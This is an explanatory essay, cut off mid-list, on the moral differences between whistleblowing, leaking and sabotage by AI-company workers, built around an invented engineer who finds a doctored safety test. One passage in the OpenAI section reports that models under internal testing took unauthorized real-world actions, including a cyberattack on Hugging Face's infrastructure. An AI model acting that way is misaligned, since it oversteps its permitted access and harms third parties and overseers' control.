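# Whistleblowing, leaking and sabotage by technology workers: the moral differences

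## What technology workers have access to and what they owe their employers

A technology worker who believes an employer is acting dangerously or wrongly can respond by whistleblowing, leaking or sabotage. Whistleblowing is reporting the danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Leaking is releasing confidential material without permission, and sabotage is deliberately damaging or disrupting the work from within. All three depend on being an insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor with access that outsiders lack. The same insider may be able to do all three, but a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

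In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company is preparing a new model for launch. The company tests whether the model will help a user break into computer networks, and the launch goes ahead only if the model refuses often enough. Eight days before the launch, the engineer opens the raw test log and finds that the model failed. The summary sent to the executives lists the model as passing, and she can see from the file's history that someone changed the figure by hand.

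She can blow the whistle by taking both versions to a manager or a regulator. She can leak the company's internal files by posting them online. Posting the model itself would also be leaking, but with much larger consequences, because anyone with enough computing power could run it. Or she can sabotage the launch by corrupting the software that will deliver the model to customers. She may also be mistaken. As far as she can tell from her screen, a colleague could have found a fault in the test, run it again and corrected the figure without writing down why.

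Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were having arguments of this general kind in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. By their account, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful models, and some want to stop training new ones altogether. Some also fear that executives will put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for security. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports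 that they included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company in September over safety. These workers disagree with their former or present leaders about how much danger there is and how much of it to accept. The engineer's concern is narrower. She has found an apparently false record, which makes her case easier to judge than most real ones. Some of the people who spoke to Mills already face the question in practice, because any insider who described an unreleased model without permission was leaking.

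### What insiders can reach

Much of what an AI company wants to keep private consists of ordinary records, such as test logs, emails, contracts, customer data and launch plans. Nearly every employee can open some of these because they need them to do their job. The engineer's two versions of the test result are such records. People can learn facts by reading a copy of a record, so records are natural evidence for a report of wrongdoing.

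Research secrets are harder to keep track of. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a casual conversation or by leaving a screen in view. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an employee who left with a year's worth of such methods could, in principle, save a rival that had none of them about two thirds of its computing costs for the same result, without taking any files.

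The model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers repeatedly until its output improves. The final numbers are the model's weights. According to RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, a thief who had the weights would also need the computing power to run the model and the architecture, meaning the structure into which the numbers fit. A skilled person might infer the architecture from the weights. Producing the weights is the expensive part. At the time, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for roughly 750 words.

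Someone who reads a leaked memo about the engineer's model learns that it failed a test, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model that failed. While the company alone holds the weights, customers send their requests to the company's computers, where staff can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. Staff can't do any of this to someone running their own copy, who can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

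A model's weights are in one respect easier to guard than a memo. A person can photograph or remember a memo, but the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few secured machines and has a fair chance of noticing a transfer of that size. Most work with a model also doesn't require free access to the whole file, and RAND urged companies to cut the number of people who have it. Plenty of employees at an AI company could therefore leak a memo but not a model's weights. Suppose the engineer is one of the few who could leak both.

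She can also reach the computers that train models, the software that tests them, and the services that deliver them to customers. Engineers need this access to maintain the systems, but the permissions that let her repair a launch system also let her break it, and she could do so without copying anything or telling anyone.

### The duties in play

The engineer promised confidentiality when she took the job. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, treats confidentiality as a general duty of people who work in computing. In its code of ethics, ACM (2018) asks them to protect confidential information such as trade secrets, client data and research data. ACM makes an exception for information that is evidence of a breach of the law, of the organisation's own rules or of the code, but even then allows disclosure only to "appropriate authorities". Falsifying data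 breaches the code, so if the engineer's suspicion is right, her two files fall under the exception. She could plausibly give them to a regulator under this rule, but not publish them online.

Loyalty is the most disputable item. ACM names no duty of loyalty to an employer and puts the public good first throughout. Still, many people would think less of the engineer if she went to a newspaper before asking her own team what had happened. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) helps explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010), he recognised five basic duties: to keep promises, to put right the wrongs one has done, to return benefits, to do good and not to harm. Loyalty to an employer looks like a mixture of keeping promises and returning benefits. The engineer agreed to work for the company's ends, and her colleagues taught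 and trusted her. Neither duty requires her to help the company hide a failed test.

The duty to be honest with colleagues has firmer support. The ACM asks computing workers to disclose a system's limitations and problems fully to the appropriate parties, and whoever changed the figure without good reason broke that duty. The engineer would break it too if she planted a fault in the launch system and then kept quiet in the meeting where her team tried to find it.

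Respect for property covers the company's inventions as well as its machines. Under ACM's code, an organisation has a right to restrict access to its systems and data, so long as the restrictions are consistent with the rest of the code. The engineer has permission to use the password to maintain the launch system, but not to wreck it. ACM does allow people to disrupt malicious systems without authorisation, but only in exceptional circumstances and with extraordinary precautions against harming others. ACM's example is an invented web host that knowingly serves criminals and has ignored repeated requests to stop, which is far worse than a company having one suspect test result.

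The two remaining duties concern harm, and they can conflict. The first is not to harm people, and ACM counts unjustified damage to property or reputation and unjustified disclosure of information as harm. The second is to prevent harm, which the engineer would fail to do by closing the log and saying nothing. ACM obliges computing workers to report signs of risk in a system, and accepts that they may have to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing. It also warns that misguided reports do damage, and asks people to assess the facts before making one.

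| Duty | Report to a regulator | Post the internal files | Post the model | Break the launch system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Falls under the exception, if her suspicion is right | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Loyalty | Strains it, more so if she bypasses her managers | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Honesty to colleagues | Keeps it, unless she lies about the report | Breaks it if she lies to hide her part | Breaks it if she lies to hide her part | Breaks it, since a secret fault misleads everyone who works on the system |
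| Respect for property | Keeps it | Breaks it where the files hold trade secrets | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Not harming others | Risks an unfair accusation | Risks harm to people whose details are in the files | Risks harm to anyone a misuser targets | Risks harm to customers who rely on the system |
| Preventing harm | Serves it if the regulator acts in time | Serves it if public pressure stops the launch | Mostly defeats it | Serves it until someone repairs the system |

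Two of these entries may look odd. Sabotage can leave every secret intact, so a person who cares only about confidentiality would have to consider it better than a leak. There is also an argument for posting the model, because outside researchers could then run the test honestly. But a model that helps people break into networks would also reach people who want to do that, which the test was meant to prevent.

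### Pro tanto wrongs

Each act in the table is open to some moral objection, or at least carries some risk, but that does not make every one of them wrong overall. Philosophers call an act a pro tanto wrong (Latin for "to that extent") when there is a real objection to it that stronger reasons can outweigh.

Much of this idea comes from Ross. He called his five duties prima facie duties but regretted the phrase, because it suggests that they only seem to be duties. He meant real considerations that a person has to weigh. Immanuel Kant had held that lying is always wrong, even to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is. Ross thought the lie permissible in such a case because, although the duty not to lie still counts, saving the friend matters far more.

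Ross thought the duty not to harm was more pressing than the duty to do good, and that promises and debts of gratitude generally outweigh a modest gain in overall good. On this view, a slightly better launch would not justify the engineer in breaking her promise of confidentiality, but preventing serious attacks on computer networks might. Posting the model would need a much stronger justification than posting the test log, because it exposes strangers to harm.

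A duty also keeps some force when other reasons outweigh it. If the engineer is right to go to a regulator, her promise still gives her a reason to hand over only the two versions of the test result and no customer files.

Boot (2022) notes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that whistleblowing is often thought to need a justification of this kind. A report can go to someone inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority or to the public through the media, and he finds that the public route raises the most ethical questions. That seems right for the engineer, since it is hard to find any promise she breaks by showing the log to her own manager. The label can also mislead if it makes the act sound bad as a whole, because the harm a disclosure prevents counts in its favour even when the disclosure breaks a promise, which counts against it.

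### Milder options

The engineer has other choices, and most of them breach fewer duties. She can argue inside the company by asking whoever edited the figure for an explanation, pressing for a new test, or writing to the executives who approve launches. ACM advises people to consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and to accept responsibility if they do break it.

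Technology workers can sometimes change their employer's position by arguing. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI said that what it sees in its technology ultimately drives its positions. Employees of several AI companies have also signed open letters, and more than 1,000 backed one petition about the pace of AI development. Leading researchers have influence, according to Curi, because they are scarce and companies badly need them. Ordinary engineers have less to bargain with. Tolerance of argument also does not extend to mishandling confidential material. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with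 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

She has good grounds to refuse to prepare this launch, because the ACM holds that a computing professional's own ethical judgment should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment. But her manager can probably give the job to someone else.

Or she can resign, quietly or with a public explanation. When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed Coxon's warning about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best. A public resignation can warn people without releasing any documents, but it also ends her access and her say in the launch,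 which may go ahead a week later.

If the milder options fail, or if eight days is too short to try them, the engineer is left with the three acts, and the list of duties does not fully rank them. It also matters whether she can undo the effects if she is wrong about the test, how openly she acts, who can hold her to account, and whom the act harms. Other people could probably have opened that log too. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the one who most overrates the act decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

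## Whistleblowing: reporting wrongdoing to someone who can act on it

The engineer could take both versions of the test result to someone who can stop the launch. Whether that makes her a whistleblower depends on the definition. In *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, Hersh found some consensus on many features of whistleblowing but no universally agreed definition. The main disagreement is over who has to receive the report.

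### What counts as whistleblowing

Many researchers start from a 1985 definition by the American management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. They define a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. A memo to a manager counts, because the manager may be able to act.

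The philosopher Sissela Bok had given a narrower account in 1980. Her whistleblower is an insider who raises an alarm about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest, and who in doing so dissents, breaches loyalty and accuses particular people. Bok also required the threat to be concrete and imminent, not just a vague foreboding. That requirement is hard to meet for AI workers who mainly fear systems that nobody has built yet.

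Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for an even narrower definition. He described whistleblowing as "a dissenting act of public accusation" that requires disloyalty to the organisation, a free choice and an outside recipient. On this view, an auditor who reports fraud because her job requires it is not a whistleblower. Jubb's definition does not depend on motive, whereas Boot's includes the aim of ending a harmful policy.

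| | Who discloses | What | To whom | Must permission be lacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and Miceli | A current or former member | Illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices | Anyone who may be able to act, inside or outside | No |
| Bok | Someone within the organisation | Neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest | Chiefly the public, after trying inside routes | In effect yes, since the act breaches loyalty |
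| Jubb | Someone with privileged access to the organisation's information | Illegality or other wrongdoing | An outside party only | In effect yes, since the act conflicts with confidentiality or the organisation's rights over its information |
| Boot | Someone who comes across wrongdoing at work | Wrongdoing in her own organisation | A manager, an authority, or the public through the media | No |

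If the engineer emails the log to her manager, she is a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition and Boot's, but not under Jubb's. If she takes it to a newspaper, she would be a whistleblower under Boot's and Jubb's definitions. Under Near and Miceli's, her status would depend on whether a newspaper "may be able" to do anything. A newspaper can't halt a launch, though publicity can push a company or a regulator into halting one. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2020) discuss the popular image of the press as a watchdog uniquely suited to hear from whistleblowers. However, a regulator can often demand the original test files, while a newspaper can only ask for them.

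The Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, also counts refusing to take part in wrongdoing as whistleblowing, according to Nadler and Schulman's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector*. That definition seems too broad, since a person can refuse without telling anyone about the wrongdoing.

Jubb's version has a different drawback. It makes whistleblowing disloyal by definition, which counts against every case from the start, while the engineer's email to her manager breaks no promise. It is simpler to count any report to someone who can act on it as whistleblowing, whether that person is a manager, a regulator or a journalist, and then ask what, if anything, the report breaches. An insider who gives a journalist confidential files without permission may be both whistleblowing and leaking.

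### De George's conditions

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, set out the best-known conditions for reporting wrongdoing outside a company. He developed them partly by thinking about the engineers who worked on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind.

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
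2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern known.
3. If the superior does nothing effective, she has exhausted the internal procedures, going as far as the board if necessary.
4. She has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

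An employee who meets the first three conditions may go public. One who meets all five must.

The engineer arguably meets the first condition, since a model that helps people break into computer networks could do a lot of damage. The second and third are harder for her to meet, because she has eight days and her superior may be the person who edited the figure. Nadler and Schulman report that William Black, a former US financial regulator and whistleblower, advises public employees to try the responsible oversight bodies first unless the threat to public safety is imminent. A similar exception seems sensible for companies too.

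Oddly, De George's fourth condition, convincing evidence, applies only when whistleblowing is a duty, so an employee could be permitted to accuse her company in public with very little evidence. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, which is mainly about government secrets, is stricter. It requires that a justified disclosure contain nothing the whistleblower knows to be false and nothing for which she lacks adequate evidence. This is the better rule, because a false accusation hurts the accused colleague whether or not the accuser had a duty to speak. In the engineer's case, the files prove that someone changed a number, but they don't show why.

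Kumar and Santoro also propose a test of intent, under which a disclosure is provisionally justified if the whistleblower expects to risk more harm to herself than she stands to gain. But fewer whistleblowers would pass this test in countries that protect and reward them better. Kumar and Santoro concede that someone acting purely out of self-interest can still help bring criminals to justice. An insider's motive is a reason to check her story more carefully, but Jubb was right to leave motive out of his definition of whistleblowing.

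Kumar and Santoro discuss a more serious worry, raised by the political theorist Rahul Sagar. An insider sees only part of the picture and can't know what constraints the decision-makers faced, so Sagar thinks she should defer to them when national security is at stake. Kumar and Santoro reply that everyone who acts under uncertainty has this problem, and that Sagar's standard would rule out all whistleblowing. Their reply is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it gives the engineer less help in deciding whether to report, because documents she can't see may contain an innocent explanation. This is a good reason for her to prefer a recipient who can see them.

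### Thirty whistleblowers

De George's steps start inside the organisation and move outside it, and many well-known whistleblowers have followed the same order. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews and established news outlets where he could. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% had gone outside it by their last report.

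Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. This is a range because the evidence was unclear in some cases. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, although it helped those of 17% to 30%. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third seemed to have a grudge as well.

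Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful, famous reports. An employee whose manager fixes the problem the same week rarely becomes known as a whistleblower, so nobody can tell from these cases how often internal reporting works. The sample also leaves out sincere people who turned out to be mistaken, and the engineer may be one of them.

The sample of 30 is small, too. If 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, the true share across the two lists could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 75%. The sample also mixes different acts. It includes Chelsea Manning, who gave classified American files to WikiLeaks, and Erin Brockovich, an outsider who exposed a company she had never worked for. All the cases predate ChatGPT.

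Ordinary reports probably look quite different from famous ones. According to figures that Beri and Baker cite, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The SEC pays awards only after large penalties, and often years later, so these figures don't show how many tips were wrong. But they do suggest that a typical tip doesn't bring down a company.

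### Warnings inside OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning the company about its security for years (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). According to five people familiar with the matter, some staff had begun raising concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and employees took them to top leaders and the board. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

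OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and does not keep its models' weights in the shared store. One source told Reuters that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. On 2 November, the day before the Reuters report, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join a new security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The warnings may have helped prompt these steps, but it is hard to tell from outside.

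Two employees also emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw the emails, reported that the executives ignored the warnings (also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives told the employees that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, the company's AI "went rogue", in the newspaper's words. Fortune (2026) reported that models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure.

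Reporters seldom hear about warnings that executives act on promptly, so we can't tell from these accounts how OpenAI usually responds. But in both accounts, the people at the top had heard about the trouble. This undermines an assumption behind De George's second and third conditions, that trouble persists because the people at the top haven't heard about it.

Going to the press would have been a poor substitute for some of these employees, because telling a newspaper exactly which store of code was unprotected would also have told thieves. They needed an outside body that could keep a secret, or at least an internal channel independent of the managers they were complaining about. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's official whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. According to a survey described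 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most insiders at leading AI companies don't know whether their employer has an internal whistleblowing policy.

### Davis and complicity

Under De George's fifth condition, an employee who has warned everyone up to the board has no duty to say anything more if she expects the public to ignore her too. The American philosopher Michael Davis thought that a theory with this result was mistaken about whistleblowing. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argued that the standard theory, which is essentially De George's, conflicts with the facts about actual whistleblowers.

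He made three objections to the standard theory. It treats the duty to blow the whistle as similar to a passer-by's duty to rescue someone when that takes little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. It requires serious harm to the public, but many whistleblowers expose wrongs that put nobody in danger. And it requires a good chance of preventing the harm, but whistleblowers seldom prevent it.

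The 30 cases support the point about the burden on whistleblowers. They also give some support to the point about harm, since fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing in the sample (23%), just ahead of safety violations (20%). They can't test the point about failure, because Beri and Baker chose cases that had succeeded. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misreads it, because De George already excuses an employee from reporting when the risk to her is too great, and fraud can do serious harm without injuring anyone.

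Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Boisjoly argued against the launch in January 1986, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people on board. He then testified before the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. Nobody could save the crew by then, so Davis thought preventing harm did not explain well why Boisjoly ought to testify. A defender of De George could answer that honest testimony made the next shuttle safer.

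For Davis, the duty comes from complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong. An employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, when:

- the information comes from her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent;
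- both beliefs are justified and true.

The engineer probably meets these conditions if someone falsified the figure, because her job is to prepare the launch. If a colleague had only corrected an error, her belief might be justified but false, and she would have no duty. She can't tell from her desk which happened, so the requirement that her belief be true gives her little help in deciding, though it makes sense as an account of when the duty exists.

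Complicity is also a poor explanation of why bystanders should speak up. An accountant at the same company might happen to see the log without ever having worked on the model. He has contributed nothing to the launch, so Davis's theory gives him hardly any reason to speak, although he could prevent as much harm as the engineer could. The engineer might also reduce her contribution by refusing further work on the launch. Davis could say that her earlier work still contributes, but if it didn't, she could avoid complicity while somebody else shipped the model. Complicity explains why the engineer has a stronger duty than the accountant, but it can't be the only reason either of them has to speak.

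### Reporting as part of the job

In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) distinguish between seeing whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, for use as a last resort, and seeing it as an ordinary duty of people who work in an organisation. In a book on the same subject, they argue that whistleblowing as individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, whereas reporting is a duty when it belongs to the organisation's own practices of accountability.

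Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that jobs in an organisation depend on one another. Executives can decide properly about a launch only if the testers report truthfully, and the testers' work is pointless if somebody changes the results before the executives see them. One person's wrongdoing therefore stops other people from doing their jobs, and anyone who notices it owes it to the rest to say so. The engineer should report the altered figure because that is part of doing her job well, and she needs no special courage or theory of harm to see this.

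This explains the duty to report internally better than De George or Davis does, and it also covers the accountant. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, likewise want an institution's members to be the first to oversee what it does. Membership is a narrower basis for a duty than citizenship, which is probably an advantage. Delmas, in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, argues that ordinary citizens have a much narrower duty to report crime than governments claim.

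The weakest premise seems to be that the organisation can correct itself. Jing objects that the account suits transparent organisations in which wrongdoing is a one-off, and that secretive ones are different. AI companies keep much of their work secret, for good and bad reasons. If the engineer's report goes to the person who edited the figure, a duty to report internally will not stop the launch.

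Santoro raises other difficulties in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a reply to a related account by Ceva and Ferretti. He wants whistleblowing to remain a last resort, and he points out that people in a hierarchy have unequal power to resist wrongdoing. A junior tester who keeps quiet seems less blameworthy than a head of testing who does the same. His last-resort condition is more persuasive for public disclosures than for an email to the next manager up, because delaying that email mostly gives the problem time to get worse.

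### Dangerous but legal

In a variant of the engineer's case, nobody edited the file. The executives read that the model had failed its test and decided to launch it anyway, which no law forbade. The danger is the same as before, but she has no forged record to report.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Six of them signed anonymously. Another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Some laws have since begun to protect reports of serious danger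 as well as lawbreaking.

The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies should not enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk. They should let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should let employees raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected. They should not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories said employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate process existed.

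Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to this last principle in a thread on X that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam accepted that whistleblower protections must exist in some form. But he wrote that disclosing a leading laboratory's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", however good the intentions, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit. He also feared that it would damage trust inside the companies. He said staff had long been free to voice worries about AI in public as long as they didn't share confidential information, and that if safety staff announced they might break this rule, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings.

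Achiam is right that some of what AI companies know is dangerous to publish. A training method can help a rival or a hostile government, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks can help a criminal. The letter's wording leaves room for his objection, because the third principle explicitly protects trade secrets while the fourth only discourages unnecessary disclosure. But most warnings don't need the dangerous details. The engineer can report that the model failed its test, and by how much, without explaining how to make it attack a network. William Saunders, another signatory, describes a similar approach in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In his example, an employee reports through the anonymous process, waits 30 days without an answer, and then talks to a reporter while sharing as little confidential information as possible.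 He considers it an abuse to skip the process and post intellectual property online.

The argument about trust is harder to settle. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought out her ethical views before launches, knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This only partly answers Achiam, because her colleagues trusted her to object inside the company and he was worried about what people would say outside it. There is also some doubt about how free staff are when they keep to the rule. In October 2025 Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, commented publicly on accusations that the company had intimidated its critics, and began by saying that the post was "possibly a risk to my whole career" (Fortune, 2025).

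Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good. He thought that if things are bad enough, an employee should break the rule and accept the consequences, but that it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball her. Expecting employees to accept the consequences would probably deter careless disclosures, but it would also deter some careful ones, because the people with the best evidence aren't always those who can best afford to lose their jobs.

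Even when a company acts legally, an employee may have found wrongdoing or may only disagree with a policy. Nadler and Schulman pass on advice that anyone thinking of going to the press should ask which it is. Suppose the engineer's company had publicly promised never to release a model that failed this test. Launching it would break that promise and deceive the public, even if it were legal. Jacob Hilton, who also signed the letter, argued that outsiders have no good way to tell whether AI companies keep such promises, and that an employee who sees one broken may have nobody to tell except the company.

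If the company had made no promise but was hiding the result from customers, the engineer would still have something important to disclose. If it had published the result and launched anyway, she would only be disagreeing with the decision to launch, and she could argue against it publicly without disclosing anything.

### Frances Haugen's two disclosures

Frances Haugen faced conduct that was harmful but mostly legal. She worked on political misinformation as a product manager at Facebook, and she copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. In one document, the company's own researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. No law clearly prohibited a company from running such a product.

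With the help of lawyers, Haugen filed complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled its investors, because its public statements didn't match what its researchers had found. This was whistleblowing under all but the narrowest definitions, since she was an insider reporting suspected wrongdoing to a body that could investigate and fine the company. It also got round the gap in the law, because misleading investors about harm to teenagers' self-image may be illegal even if causing that harm is legal. OpenAI insiders found a similar legal basis in July 2024, when they complained that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports.

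Haugen also gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. In October she revealed her name on television and testified before the US Senate. Giving the newspaper confidential files without Facebook's agreement was leaking. It was arguably also whistleblowing, because she was telling people who could put pressure on the company about suspected harm. Facebook said the coverage misrepresented its research. Within two weeks of the first stories, it paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram.

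A defence of Haugen's complaint to the SEC doesn't automatically cover the documents she gave the newspaper. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so it needed evidence about Facebook's statements to them. It could examine the files without publishing them, but it has no power to redesign Instagram. The press could reach parents and legislators, who cared about the harm itself, though publication exposed internal discussions that employees had expected to stay private. It is hard to say whether Haugen could have had the same effect with fewer documents, and she had to choose them before she knew which ones would matter.

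## Leaking: releasing confidential information without permission

Haugen's disclosure to the *Wall Street Journal* was arguably both a leak and whistleblowing. It would have been a leak even if the documents had shown nothing wrong, because she didn't have permission to release them. Whether a leak is also whistleblowing depends on what the material shows and who receives it.

If the engineer emails the altered test result to her manager, she is blowing the whistle but not leaking, because her manager is allowed to see it. She would be leaking if she told a friend at a rival company the launch date, but that wouldn't expose any wrongdoing.

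Permission can be hard to establish. A company can give it in writing, a manager can give it in conversation, and some jobs include it, so a press officer who shows a reporter an unreleased product is not leaking. If the law entitles an employee to take evidence to a regulator, her report isn't a leak even if her employer objects.

Leakers are not always dissenters. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) gives the example of senior officials under George W. Bush who told reporters that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA. Delmas describes this as an attempt to discredit Plame's husband, who had found no evidence for a claim about Iraq's weapons. The leak put Plame in danger and exposed no wrongdoing.

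It also matters why the material is private. Some philosophers of intelligence work distinguish confidentiality, which matters morally in itself, from secrecy, which is only as valuable as what it helps to achieve. The engineer's company holds customer records in confidence because customers provided them on that understanding. The altered test result is only secret, and if hiding it helps nobody except the person who changed it, the secrecy has no value. The engineer's promise to her employer may still cover the file, however.

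### Content, selection and recipient

Leaks can reveal anything from wrongdoing to information the public has no claim to know. In between are leaks about lawful conduct that people would still want to debate, such as a decision to launch the engineer's model after the executives had seen it fail.

Leaks also differ in how carefully the leaker chose the material. Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents, too many for anyone to have read beforehand. A leaker who passes on files she hasn't read can't know whom they might hurt or whether they serve her purpose. But choosing what to leak can also mislead people. If the engineer released both versions of the result but held back an email explaining that the original test was faulty, readers would get a false impression even though both documents were genuine.

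It also matters who receives the leak. An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests AI models or examines how companies handle them, can understand a test log and may have agreed to keep it private. A journalist has no such duty to the company, but can check the material and remove names before publishing. If the engineer posts the files online, anyone can read them and nobody edits them first.

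These features matter most in combination. Sending one test result to an evaluator would be about the mildest leak the engineer could commit, while posting the company's whole file server, including that result, would be among the worst.

### Delmas on political vigilantism

Most philosophical work on leaking is about governments. Delmas considers several explanations of what is wrong with giving classified information to the public in a basically democratic country, then settles on her own.

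A leaker may be breaking a promise, but Delmas argues that the weight of a promise depends partly on its content, and that a gangster who promises to keep quiet about a murder has no duty to do so. She is willing to assume that officials have a real duty of secrecy, but thinks that other duties can outweigh it. A leaker may also be disloyal, but people can break the law out of concern for their country, and in any case motive doesn't settle whether an act was right.

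She gives more attention to the argument that leaks cause harm. She accepts that they can endanger agents and soldiers, but argues that editing can prevent much of this and that governments often exaggerate the danger. She also accepts that leaks reduce trust in government, but thinks trust is worth keeping only if the institution deserves it.

Delmas's own answer is that leaking is a form of vigilantism, which she calls political vigilantism. An ordinary vigilante takes over the work of the police. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee has argued that traitors and spies do something similar when they intrude on the state's control of force. Delmas thinks leakers instead breach the boundary around state secrets, in order to challenge how the state uses its power. In a democracy, citizens decide together, through elections and laws, who may keep what secret, and a leaker overrides that decision on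 her own.

Disclosure needs much less justification under a tyranny. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the artist Ai Weiwei published a list of the children who had died, which the Chinese government had failed to compile. Delmas counts this as political vigilantism too, but doubts that it needed any special justification.

On this account, leaking a democratic state's secrets is a pro tanto wrong, which fits Boot's view of public disclosures. Delmas thinks such a leak can be justified when:

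1. the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate;
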